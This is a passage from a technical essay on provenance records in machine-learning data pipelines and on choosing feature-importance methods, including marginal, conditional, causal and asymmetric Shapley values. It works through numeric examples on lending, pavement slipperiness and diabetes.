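Suppose the lender's training table has three customers with known incomes of 2, 4 and 9, and the lender fills in missing incomes with the median, 4. A new applicant with a debt payment of 1 and no recorded income is therefore assigned an income of 4 and a ratio of 0.25. Her score is 40 − 25 = 15, so the lender approves her. If the lender deletes the customer who earns 9, the median falls to 3, the applicant's ratio rises to 1/3, and her score becomes 30 − 33.3 = −3.3. The lender now refuses her because another person's record was deleted, even with the model's weights held fixed. Yet the row lineage of her entry contains only her own row.

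This happens in PROLIT's published example, which also uses the Titanic data. The age of passenger 234 was missing, and the script filled it with the median age. Her provenance graph contains the missing value, the filling step and the new value, but no other passengers. As Missier and colleagues explain, the graph leaves out the other values because they didn't change, but every known age went into the median. A reader can guess from the filling step's label, "median(age)", that the other ages were used, but a query for everything the new value derives from won't find them.

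The script in the example also fills in missing ages with the median before it splits the passengers into training and test sets. The median used in the training rows therefore depends partly on the ages of test passengers. Developers normally try to prevent this because it can make a model look better in tests than it is. The effect on the median is probably tiny, but people would hope to find this kind of mistake with a provenance record, and this record doesn't show it.

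Standardising a column subtracts its mean from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, so deleting one row usually changes every standardised value.

Belhajjame and colleagues address this by separating *localised* steps, which can be repeated from the linked rows alone, from *contextual* steps, such as filling with a median. For contextual steps they keep a copy of the whole input table. The copy lets them recompute a value correctly, but the row links still don't show what that value depends on.

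PROV itself could express the full dependence, but in a table of 30,000 rows with 1,000 gaps, linking each filled value to each of the 29,000 known ones would take 29 million links. Recording the median as a separate entity takes only 30,000 links, because the median derives from the 29,000 known values and the 1,000 filled values derive from the median.

### What the records cost and where capture fails

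Belhajjame and colleagues built TensProv to make provenance small enough to keep in memory. It records links between rows in a compact index and adds a short string of bits for the columns. For the lender's feature construction, the string 111 would mean that the two existing columns produced a third, and 101 would mean that the next step kept the first and third columns. TensProv can combine the row links and column bits to infer where most single values came from, without storing a link for each one.

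They compared the memory this uses with the memory used by Chapman and colleagues' tool on three pipelines. One pipeline predicts whether someone is a suitable borrower, another whether an offender will reoffend, and the third whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Pipeline | Input rows | TensProv | Chapman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.36 MB | 187 MB |
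| Compas | 7,214 | 3.52 MB | 219 MB |
| Census | 32,561 | 10.44 MB | 4,012 MB |

The Census pipeline ends with 104 columns, so the older tool needs roughly 1.2 kilobytes for every value in the finished table. TensProv added less than two seconds to each pipeline and answered queries within milliseconds. For a join of two tables with more than a million rows each, the older tool needed about 3 GB, while TensProv needed either 6.5 MB or 29 MB (the paper gives both figures). The older tool failed on the next larger join, which had around 1.9 million rows on each side.

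TensProv's developers made these measurements themselves, comparing it with only one other tool, which has a different purpose. TensProv is for people who want to query a pipeline while they are still building it, whereas the older tool writes to a permanent store. A lender that expects complaints a year after a refusal needs the permanent store, or has to save TensProv's index. Developers sometimes add artificial rows to balance the data, and TensProv records a source for such a row only when it can establish one.

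Capture can also fail because software changes. The MLInspect system captures provenance by replacing the functions that manipulate data with its own versions. Belhajjame and colleagues could not get it to run with Python 3.13.2, and they suspect that this approach will keep breaking as libraries evolve.

Sometimes a tool works but has no place to record the information. Vonderhaar and colleagues wanted to record the data preparation steps for two small models. They judged that five popular platforms, including MLflow and Weights & Biases, can track versions of datasets and models but are not suited to recording preparation steps. They chose yProv4ML instead, a Python library that follows the PROV standard. It had no proper place for these steps either, so they had to save the removal of empty rows and the standardising of values as model parameters, which they call "incorrect".

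For one of the models, a simple linear regression, Vonderhaar and colleagues followed the saved steps in Excel and got the same line, so the record was complete enough for people who knew where to look. But in PROV, cleaning is an activity that turns one dataset into another. If a tool stores it as a property of the model, a query that follows derivations from the training table back to the raw file will probably miss it. They also treat a complete record as a way to verify that a model is interpretable, which goes too far for anything more complicated than their regression. A person can have every step on file and still not understand why a large model refused a loan.

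### Derivation and importance

A provenance record shows what was derived from what, but not how much each source affected the output. The applicant's ratio is derived from her income and her debt payment, and the record shows both links the same way whether or not a small error in the payment would change the decision. The record also doesn't show whether the sources were correct. If a clerk mistyped the debt payment, the record will still link the ratio to the wrong number.

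Database researchers have tried to rank sources by importance. Glavic and colleagues describe a measure called responsibility, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other records one must delete to make a record indispensable. In the polynomial ab + ac, record *a* is indispensable from the start, so its responsibility is 1. Record *b* becomes indispensable once *c* is deleted, so its responsibility is 1/2. Shapley values, which average a record's contribution over all orders in which the records could be added, are 2/3 for *a* and 1/6 each for *b* and *c*.

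Both measures rank records by how much a row's presence in the table depends on them. The row may depend entirely on *a* and still have almost no effect on any prediction. Missier and colleagues therefore combine PROLIT's records with separate estimates of how much each training row influenced a prediction.

Provenance that covers a model's own computation can also speed up tests of how the model's inputs affect its output. In *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024) record a graph of every intermediate value that a model computes for a prediction and the operations that connect these values. They then run an explainer that changes one input at a time, and use the graph to recompute only the values that depend on that input. Without the graph, the explainer would have taken over 30 hours on a model that classifies documents by topic and has more than 50,000 inputs.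 In tests on samples of up to 1,000 inputs, the graph made the explainer about 100,000 times faster.

In one part of the document model, only two inputs had an influence above 0.01 on the output, and most had less than 0.0001. The graph connected all of them to the output, so identifying the two that mattered required changing the inputs.

The method helps much less with neural networks, because almost every input reaches almost every later value, so the graph rules out very little. On a credit-scoring network, using the full graph gave no real speedup. Removing the less important links made the explainer up to four times faster, after a one-off search for the links to remove, but made its answers approximate. In one example with half the links removed, five of the six most influential features stayed in the top six, and the top three were unchanged. Recording the graph also made the network's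 predictions take about 40% longer.

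## Choosing a feature-importance method by its causal meaning

Developers use feature scores to estimate how much each input mattered to an output, but the scores depend heavily on the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six scoring methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5, so the methods often differed on which features mattered most.

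Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes three notions of importance, following earlier work by Jiang and Owen. A feature can be important because changing it changes the model's output, because it makes the model more accurate, or because changing it in the world would change the outcome itself.

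### The Shapley formula

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who worked together. For a prediction, the features take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the payout. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the Shapley value of feature j as

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

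M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, including the empty set. v(S) is the output we attribute to the model when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when j becomes known too. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, this share is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains one of them.

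These scores have four convenient properties:

- They add up to the difference between this output and the average output.
- Two features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

No other way of scoring has all four. This can make Shapley values look free of arbitrary choices, but the result holds only after someone has chosen v. A model can't run with a blank where the income should be, so there has to be a rule for filling in the features outside S. Sarpong and Commey call this choice often the most consequential one in the whole method. The two main rules are:

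- *Marginal*: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. We keep the known values, fill in the rest from randomly chosen rows of the data, and average the outputs.
- *Conditional*: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. We fill in the rest only from cases that share the known values, and average the outputs.

The two rules give the same scores when the features are independent, which is rare in real data. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined v conditionally but, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, assumed independence and computed it marginally. In 2019, Aas and colleagues treated the marginal computation as an error and set out to correct it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum replied that year in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the computation was correct and that v should have been defined marginally too.

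### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues made their case with a very small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is simply the first one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data, the two inputs are always equal, with half of the cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). We want to explain why the output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 1/2.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
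|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional rule, we expect an output of 1, because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1. Under the marginal rule, we expect 1/2, because we draw x₁ from all the cases.

With two features, there are two possible orders and each has a weight of 1/2. The conditional values are

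φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

and the marginal values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½

φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 1/2, as they should, but the conditional rule gives half of the credit to x₂, which the model does not use. This doesn't strictly violate the guarantee that an irrelevant feature gets zero, because the guarantee covers only features that never change v, and x₂ does change the conditional v. But most people who read the scores will care about whether a feature changes f.

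The argument for the marginal rule depends on separating a person's true features from the numbers that someone feeds into the model. In the world, income may affect debt, or a third factor may affect both. Inside the computer, the inputs are causes of the output and nothing else is going on. An employee can type a different income into the form without changing anybody's salary, and the other boxes on the form will stay as they were. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore draw the others without regard to the new values, which is exactly the marginal rule:

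E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. It is also why many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional", a name that can mislead readers because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the real-world attributes they represent.

### Rows that never occur

To compute v when only x₁ = 1 is known, the marginal rule requires running the model on the row (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. This isn't a problem with f, but training could have produced another function, g, that matches f on the two real rows and outputs 0 on (0, 1) and 5 on (1, 0).

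For g, the marginal v is ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 when only x₁ is known, and the other three values stay the same. At (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are now

φ₁ = ½(3 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1.5

φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 3) = −1

The conditional values are still ¼ each. The −1 correctly describes how g works, and an engineer worried about data errors that make the columns disagree would want to know about it. But for a customer whose two values always agree, it comes entirely from a case that can't arise.

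In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) makes this objection to marginal sampling and adds that such sampling can inflate the importance of correlated features. He names Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues as the main advocates of the conditional rule.

The 2019 evidence for the conditional rule is weaker than it first looks. In simulations with 3 and 10 features, Aas and colleagues' methods came closer to the "true" Shapley values than the standard SHAP approximation did, but they had defined the true values as the conditional ones. The simulations show that these methods estimate conditional values well, but not that anyone should prefer conditional values.

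In their other test, Aas and colleagues explained the predictions of a mortgage default model with 28 features, grouping correlated features and adding up the scores in each group. For one borrower, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the standard approximation. They trust their own answer more because of the simulations. But both answers may be right, since their method measures what the borrower's values reveal about the output, while the standard approximation measures what the model does with those values. The borrower would need to know which of these the lender had computed.

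Conditional values are also harder to estimate. They require the distribution of the unknown features given each possible set of known ones, and the number of sets doubles with every added feature. Aas and colleagues found that a method based on similar past cases worked best when few features were known, while methods that assume a particular shape for the distribution worked better when many were known, so they recommend combining them. Two teams that use different estimation methods can explain the same output from the same model differently. Teams that use the marginal rule will agree if they use the same data and enough random draws.

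### Which question calls for which version

Janzing and colleagues called the conditional rule conceptually wrong. The 2026 papers are less critical of it. Gnasso writes that the choice "is not a settled matter" and that the two rules estimate different quantities. He accepts the causal argument for the marginal rule even though his own method is conditional. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every scoring method rests on assumptions and ask researchers to report theirs. Raskutti and colleagues also decline to name one correct definition of importance.

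Many users never make the choice. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal rule by default.

The marginal rule is better for finding out what the model does with its inputs, which is the goal in most debugging and in checks on whether a model uses a column it shouldn't. To learn which features carry information about the output in the population the data came from, the conditional rule is better. For example, it suits a hospital that wants to know how much a cheap test reveals about a risk score, regardless of whether the model uses that test or another one that always agrees with it.

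An audit for discrimination may need both marginal and conditional scores. Suppose that x₁ records whether someone works full time, x₂ records sex, and in some firm all the men and none of the women work full time. For a model that uses only x₁, sex has a marginal score of zero and a conditional score of ¼. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness differ in a similar way. This model completely violates demographic parity, which requires the output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, but it satisfies individual fairness, which they formalise as requiring the output to stay the same when only the attribute changes. An auditor who sees only the marginal score could easily miss the violation of demographic parity, although comparing the average outputs for men and women would reveal it more simply than any Shapley value.

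Whichever rule a team uses, the scores are estimates, and most tools report them without a margin of error. Gnasso's main contribution is a way to compute confidence intervals for a conditional importance score for the model as a whole. In one simulation with 500 rows, his 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs, depending on the feature. The simulation's five features were independent, which is the easiest case for a conditional method because the known features carry no information about the others.

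### What a zero score means

People often use feature scores to argue that a model doesn't use a particular feature, such as age. This works only if a score of zero means that the feature is irrelevant in the sense the argument requires, and in many methods it doesn't.

Linear models provide the simplest warning. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M, the marginal Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

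An applicant with an exactly average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, however large its weight in the model. Janzing and colleagues defend this result because an average value doesn't explain why an output differs from the average. But a zero for one person is no evidence that the feature is unused.

A score can also be zero because positive and negative effects cancel. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with partial dependence, a method that plots the model's average output against the value of one feature. The model multiplies two independent features, f = x₁x₂, and the average of x₂ is 0. For any value of x₁, the average output is x₁ × 0 = 0, so the plot is a flat line even though the output depends on x₁ in almost every row. Marginal Shapley values can show this dependence. If both features are −1 or 1 with equal probability, each gets a score of ½ at (1, 1). But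 effects can also cancel in Shapley values for other models, because adding a feature may raise the output in some orders and lower it in others.

Gnasso's importance score uses squared errors, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones. A score of zero therefore means that the feature adds no information about the output, whatever else is known. However, a feature that the model doesn't use can still get a positive score.

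Permutation importance is a popular measure from the accuracy family. It measures how much accuracy drops when the model is rerun with one feature's values shuffled across rows. In the example with two equal features, suppose the true outcome is x₁. Shuffling x₁ then reduces accuracy from 100% to about 50%, while shuffling x₂ changes nothing.

A permutation importance of zero means only that shuffling the feature doesn't hurt accuracy. A lender's model might, for example, have learned a weight on a random customer number that is unrelated to repayment or any other feature. Shuffling these numbers among new customers replaces noise with noise, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on average. The permutation importance is therefore zero, even though the number may decide whether a particular customer gets a loan.

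Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) drops a feature, retrains the model and compares the errors. A score of zero means that a model of the same kind can predict equally well without the feature. This helps in deciding which data to stop collecting, but only one feature at a time. Raskutti and colleagues simulated data with 18 features, of which six formed three pairs of near-copies. The outcome depended on the average of each pair, and the other 12 features were noise. Permutation importance gave high scores to both members of each pair. LOCO gave little importance to any of the six, because each had a near-copy that could replace it, and their scores were hard to distinguish from the random variation in the noise features' scores. Deleting every feature with a LOCO score near zero would therefore have removed all six features that predicted the outcome.

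### When an effect on the output is an effect in the world

Everything so far concerns the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing a feature's contribution to a prediction with its causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Under some conditions, though, we can learn about the causal effect from the contribution, and partial dependence illustrates these conditions best.

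To draw a partial dependence plot, we set the feature to some value x in every row of the data, leave the other columns alone, run the model and average the outputs. Then we repeat this for other values of x. In symbols, with C for all the other features, the height of the curve at x is

E[f(x, C)]

This is the marginal value function for a single known feature. Zhao and Hastie noticed that it has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for the effect of an intervention on an outcome Y:

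E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

A good prediction model approximates the average outcome for each combination of X and C. If we replace that average with the model, the second formula becomes the first. The partial dependence plot then shows the effect of changing X in the world, if C contains the right variables.

The sprinkler example shows how much that condition matters. The pavement is slippery on 35% of days if a farmer keeps the sprinkler off all year, and on 100% of days if it is always on. Suppose we train three models to predict slipperiness, each as accurate as its features allow. The third model also gets a reading of whether the pavement is wet, and uses only that reading to predict.

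| Features in the model | Partial dependence, sprinkler off | Partial dependence, sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 50% | 100% |
| Sprinkler and season | 35% | 100% |
| Sprinkler, season and wetness | 75% | 75% |

Only the second model gives the right answer. The first leaves out the season, which affects both the sprinkler and the rain, so it gives the same 50% that we get from only observing that the sprinkler is off. The third is the most accurate, but its plot suggests that the sprinkler has no effect. The pavement is wet on 75% of days, and changing the sprinkler column doesn't change the wetness column.

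Pearl's back-door criterion generalizes both requirements. C must not contain anything that X affects, and it must block every back-door path. A back-door path is a chain of arrows in the causal diagram that connects X with Y and begins with an arrow *into* X. The season creates such a path, and including the season in the model blocks it.

A model may need other variables besides a common cause of the feature and the outcome. In one of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams, a variable X₄ affects both the feature and the outcome, so the model needs it. But X₄ is a joint effect of X₃, which also affects the feature, and X₅, which also affects the outcome. X₃ and X₅ become statistically linked among cases with the same X₄, which creates another non-causal connection between the feature and the outcome. The model therefore also needs X₃ or X₅. Nobody can work this out from the model, so Zhao and Hastie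 require knowledge of the causal diagram as well as a model that predicts well and a suitable plot.

Zhao and Hastie tried this on data about house prices in 506 areas of Boston, to see how air pollution affects them. They trained three kinds of model, and the plots suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches a certain level, and then drop. The causal reading depends on two assumptions, which they describe as their subjective judgement. Pollution must not affect any of the other features, and those features must block every back-door path. The first seems doubtful to me, since one of the features is the percentage of lower-class residents, and people who can afford to leave a polluted area may do so. They also say that the drop could be due to something they didn't measure.

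When X affects other features, the partial dependence plot can still have a causal meaning, but a narrower one. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows *natural direct effects* on the model's output, which are the effects of changing one variable while all the others keep the values they had before the change. In the third sprinkler model, the direct effect is zero because the sprinkler affects the output only through wetness. Calculating the total effect, which includes effects through other features, requires a model of how the features affect each other.

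### Reading direct causes from a model

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study when a model can show whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome, a more modest goal than measuring its effect. For a binary feature, they set it to 1 and then to 0 in each row, take the difference in the model's output, and average the differences over the rows. This average equals the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot.

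The main theorem assumes that the model matches the true probabilities exactly, no relevant variable is missing, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal diagram rather than a numerical coincidence. Under these ideal conditions, a feature with a non-zero average is a direct cause of the outcome. The theorem also includes the converse, that a zero average rules out a direct cause. This is less reliable because a feature can raise the outcome in some cases and lower it in others, and these effects can cancel in the average.

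This result is attractive because it requires little causal knowledge. We have to know that each feature comes before the outcome, but not how the features affect each other. For m features, that is m facts instead of roughly m²/2.

The condition that no input is an effect of the outcome is easy to violate in medicine. Diabetes raises a patient's blood glucose reading, so a model that predicts diabetes from the reading violates it. In the breakfast example, both the reading and the breakfast would have non-zero effects on the output, though neither causes the disease.

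Missing variables make causal interpretation harder, and Cheng and colleagues distinguish several cases. If a direct cause is missing but the data include a feature that affects it, that feature will act as a proxy for the missing cause. In the pneumonia data, asthma was a proxy for intensive care, so asthma's non-zero effect was a sign of a real causal connection.

If the data include an *effect* of the missing cause, that feature will also stand in for it, but can lead to false positives. Suppose the severity of an infection is unrecorded and a skin temperature reading stands in for it. A warm room also raises the reading. For a given reading, a warmer room means less fever, so room temperature will affect the model's output even though it has no influence on whether patients die. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing whether a feature like room temperature is independent of the outcome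 when considered on its own, and excluding it if so. The test removes this kind of error. Others can remain, but they were rare in their experiments with partly artificial data.

They rule out any causal reading if the features omit a direct cause of the outcome and include none of that cause's own causes or effects. Taken literally, this excludes most lending models, because a borrower may lose her job a year after the loan for reasons her application couldn't reveal. The rule may be stricter than necessary. A cause with no connection to any feature behaves much like the noise in a structural causal model, and noise alone doesn't create a false link between a feature and the outcome. Hidden causes that affect both a feature and the outcome are the greater danger, and a lender can seldom be sure there are none.

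### A table for choosing

The last column of the table below gives the minimum someone must know before using the result as evidence about the world. Causal Shapley values, which use a causal diagram of the features, belong to a separate family.

| Method | Question it suits | What a zero or flat result means | What a causal claim about the world needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | Shuffling the feature doesn't reduce accuracy; the model may still use it | A different method, because a loss of accuracy is not an effect on the outcome |
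| Partial dependence | How does the average output change as we change this feature? | No effect on average; opposite effects in different rows may cancel | An accurate model, and other features that satisfy the back-door criterion |
| Marginal Shapley values | How did this input move this output away from the average? | No net contribution in this case; the model may still use the feature | A causal diagram of the features and the outcome, since the scores describe only the model |
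| Conditional Shapley values | What does knowing this value tell us about the output? | No net information in this case; a *non-zero* score doesn't show that the model uses the feature | A causal diagram, plus a way to separate the feature's own effect from that of features correlated with it |

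## Taking account of causal relations among the features

The marginal Shapley method fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, as if no feature affected another. When features do affect others, a feature that influences the outcome through another can get no credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. The season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects rentals. If the model uses only the temperature, the season always gets a marginal Shapley value of zero.

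The zero describes the model accurately, because changing the season input doesn't change the forecast. But someone who asks why the forecast for January is so low would expect the explanation to mention winter. Marginal scores also give the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day at 13 °C, although that temperature is cool for autumn and mild for winter.

### Letting the other features respond

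Causal Shapley values keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

We set the known features to their values and let the others respond as they would in the world. Setting the season to winter therefore lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season. Defenders of marginal values write their rule with the same "do", but they mean an intervention on the model's inputs. Both kinds of score explain the model's output, which may differ from what happens in the world.

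An invented example shows the difference. The model is f = 2x₂, which ignores x₁. Both features average 0, and among cases with a given x₁, x₂ averages 0.5x₁. We want to explain why the output for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 is 6, when the average output is 0.

Suppose that x₁ causes x₂. Setting x₁ to 2 raises the expected x₂ to 1 and the expected output to 2. Once x₂ is set to 3, the output is 6 whatever x₁ is. The causal Shapley values are

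φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 1

φ₂ = ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 2) = 5

The marginal values are 0 and 6, because under the marginal rule x₂ doesn't respond to x₁.

Now suppose that x₁ has no effect on x₂ and a hidden common cause links them. Setting x₁ to 2 doesn't change x₂, so the causal values return to 0 and 6. Conditional Shapley values are 1 and 5 in both situations, because *observing* that x₁ is 2 is evidence of a higher x₂.

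Heskes and colleagues work through four causal structures that all produce the same data. With the numbers above, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
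| Each affects the other | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

Asymmetric values put causes before their effects, as the next part explains. The last two rows can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one of the paper's examples, x₁ is obesity, x₂ is sleep apnoea and the model predicts hours of sleep. Obesity and sleep apnoea might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse.

Heskes and colleagues also prove that marginal and conditional values are special cases of causal values. Causal values equal marginal values if hidden common causes account for all the dependence among the features, and they equal conditional values if the features all influence each other. Anyone who reads marginal or conditional values as describing the world therefore assumes one of these two causal structures, and neither is plausible in most datasets.

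### Direct and indirect effects

We can split a causal Shapley value into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when we plug the feature's value into the model without letting the remaining features respond. The indirect effect is the further change when they do respond.

In the example where x₁ causes x₂, suppose we add x₁ first. The model ignores x₁, so setting x₁ = 2 has a direct effect of 0. Letting x₂ respond raises the expected output to 2, so the indirect effect is 2. If we add x₂ first, it is already fixed when we add x₁, so both effects of x₁ are 0. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1. The value of 5 for x₂ is entirely a direct effect, which is the only kind of effect that marginal values can include.

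This split is useful when someone objects that a feature isn't in the model. A developer can reply that x₁ has no direct effect and that its whole score comes from its influence on x₂.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

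The paper calls the causal explanation more sensible, citing psychological theories of how people judge causes, such as the idea that they compare an event with what is normal in its context. It includes no user studies but recommends them to check whether the explanations meet practitioners' needs.

### Putting causes before their effects

In the example, x₁ gets only 1, although setting it raises the expected output by 2, because the average includes the order in which x₂ comes first and x₁ adds nothing. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed averaging only over orders in which known causes precede their effects. That leaves only the order in which x₁ comes first, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 6 − 2 = 4.

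Asymmetric Shapley values fill in unknown features with the conditional rule. This gives the right answer when x₁ causes x₂. When the two features have a hidden common cause, however, neither comes first, so both orders count and x₁ wrongly gets a score of 1. Heskes and colleagues define a version that combines the restricted orders with the "do" rule, and its scores are in the last column of the table. But they argue that the "do" rule alone is enough to take account of causal knowledge.

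Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They calculated asymmetric Shapley values using only the orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. One in 495 of the possible orders meets this requirement. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. It predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so it carries a lot of information about income before those are known.

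The scores attribute about 3% of the model's accuracy to sex. This is more than it sounds, because the model was right 85% of the time and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 76% of the time. The result does not show that changing a person's sex in the world would have this effect, because the scores rest on observed associations. These equal causal effects only if nothing else, such as how people were selected for the data, links sex with the later features.

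The order can also be reversed, so that effects come before their causes. A root cause then gets credit only for what the features downstream of it don't explain. Frye and colleagues use a variant of this to test for discrimination, checking whether a sensitive attribute influences the model's output other than through features people accept as legitimate grounds for a decision.

Asymmetric values have a weakness that shows up in a model of exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is 1 half of the time. The average output is ½, and it is still ½ when we know only one input. For a case with an output of 1, the ordinary Shapley values are

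φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ¼

Now someone adds an arrow from x₁ to x₂ to the causal diagram but gives it a strength of zero, so that x₁ still has no effect on x₂. Marginal, conditional and causal values all stay at ¼. For asymmetric values, only the order that starts with x₁ remains:

φ₁ = ½ − ½ = 0

φ₂ = 1 − ½ = ½

The arrow has moved all the credit to x₂, even though it describes no effect. People are often unsure whether a weak link exists, and with this method they can't add the arrow just to be safe. Heskes and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, and that symmetric ones are much less sensitive to mistakes in the diagram.

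### Scoring the links instead of the features

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to both asymmetric and causal Shapley values in *Shapley Flow*. In their version of the sprinkler example, a model predicts slipperiness directly from the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement. Asymmetric values give all the credit to the season, although turning the sprinkler on or off would change the prediction. Causal Shapley values make the season share its credit with the features it acts through, so simply including those features in the graph shrinks its score.

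One method scores the arrows in the causal graph. Each arrow passes the current value of one variable to the next. If an arrow is removed, the variable at its end keeps using the first variable's baseline value, taken from a comparison case. An arrow's effect can depend on which other arrows are already active. For example, if the output is "x₁ or x₂" and both are 1, removing either arrow alone changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. The method therefore averages each arrow's effect over the orders in which values can travel through the graph.

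We can apply this to the earlier example by writing x₂ = 0.5x₁ + u, where u stands for everything else that affects x₂. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, u is 2. With a baseline of 0 for every variable, the scores are:

| Arrow | Score |
|---|---|
| x₁ → x₂ | 2 |
| u → x₂ | 4 |
| x₂ → output | 6 |
| x₁ → output | 0 |

The scores on the arrows into the output add up to 6, and so do the scores on the arrows that leave x₁ and u. The total is the same across any cut that separates the starting variables from the output. It makes no sense to add the 2 and the 6, because the 2 is part of the 6 further upstream.

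Cutting the graph just before the output gives the marginal scores of 0 and 6, and cutting it just after the starting variables gives the asymmetric scores of 2 and 4. Wang and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over how to fill in unknown features comes from people cutting the graph in different places. Someone who reads the whole graph doesn't have to choose where to cut it.

Shapley Flow gives a more complete explanation, but it requires knowing the full causal graph and how to compute each variable from its causes. The method of Heskes and colleagues can work with only a rough order of the features.

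### When the outcome causes the features

In medicine, the outcome often causes some of the features, as when diabetes raises a glucose reading. Explanation methods can then assign importance to a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature, even if it can't predict the outcome by itself.

Martin and Haufe study this with their breakfast example. With C for the carbohydrates eaten and Y = 1 for a patient with diabetes (0 for one without), the glucose reading is

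G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25 and is unrelated to diabetes.

To find the probability of diabetes, let r = G − 85 − 0.4C be the part of the reading that breakfast doesn't explain. It averages 0 without diabetes and 40 with it. If the noise follows a bell curve, the odds of diabetes are

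(0.15 / 0.85) × e^(0.4(r − 20))

For a reading of 130, this gives:

| Carbohydrates C | Average reading without diabetes | Average reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at G = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 99 | 139 | 93.5% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 20.8% |
| 85 | 119 | 159 | 0.5% |

A big breakfast lowers the probability of diabetes from 93.5% to 0.5% only because it offers another explanation for the high glucose reading. In the causal diagram, breakfast and diabetes both have arrows pointing to glucose. This makes glucose a *collider*, so breakfast and diabetes become associated among patients with the same reading.

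Consider the patient with C = 85 and G = 130. Someone who knows only the breakfast would still put the probability at 15%. From the reading alone, it would be 17.7%, and with both it is 0.5%. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is therefore

½(15 − 15) + ½(0.5 − 17.7) = −8.6 percentage points

A reader could easily take this to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Causal Shapley values don't remove the problem, because they explain the output of a model that does use breakfast this way. Here they make the score more negative.

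### Intervening on the context

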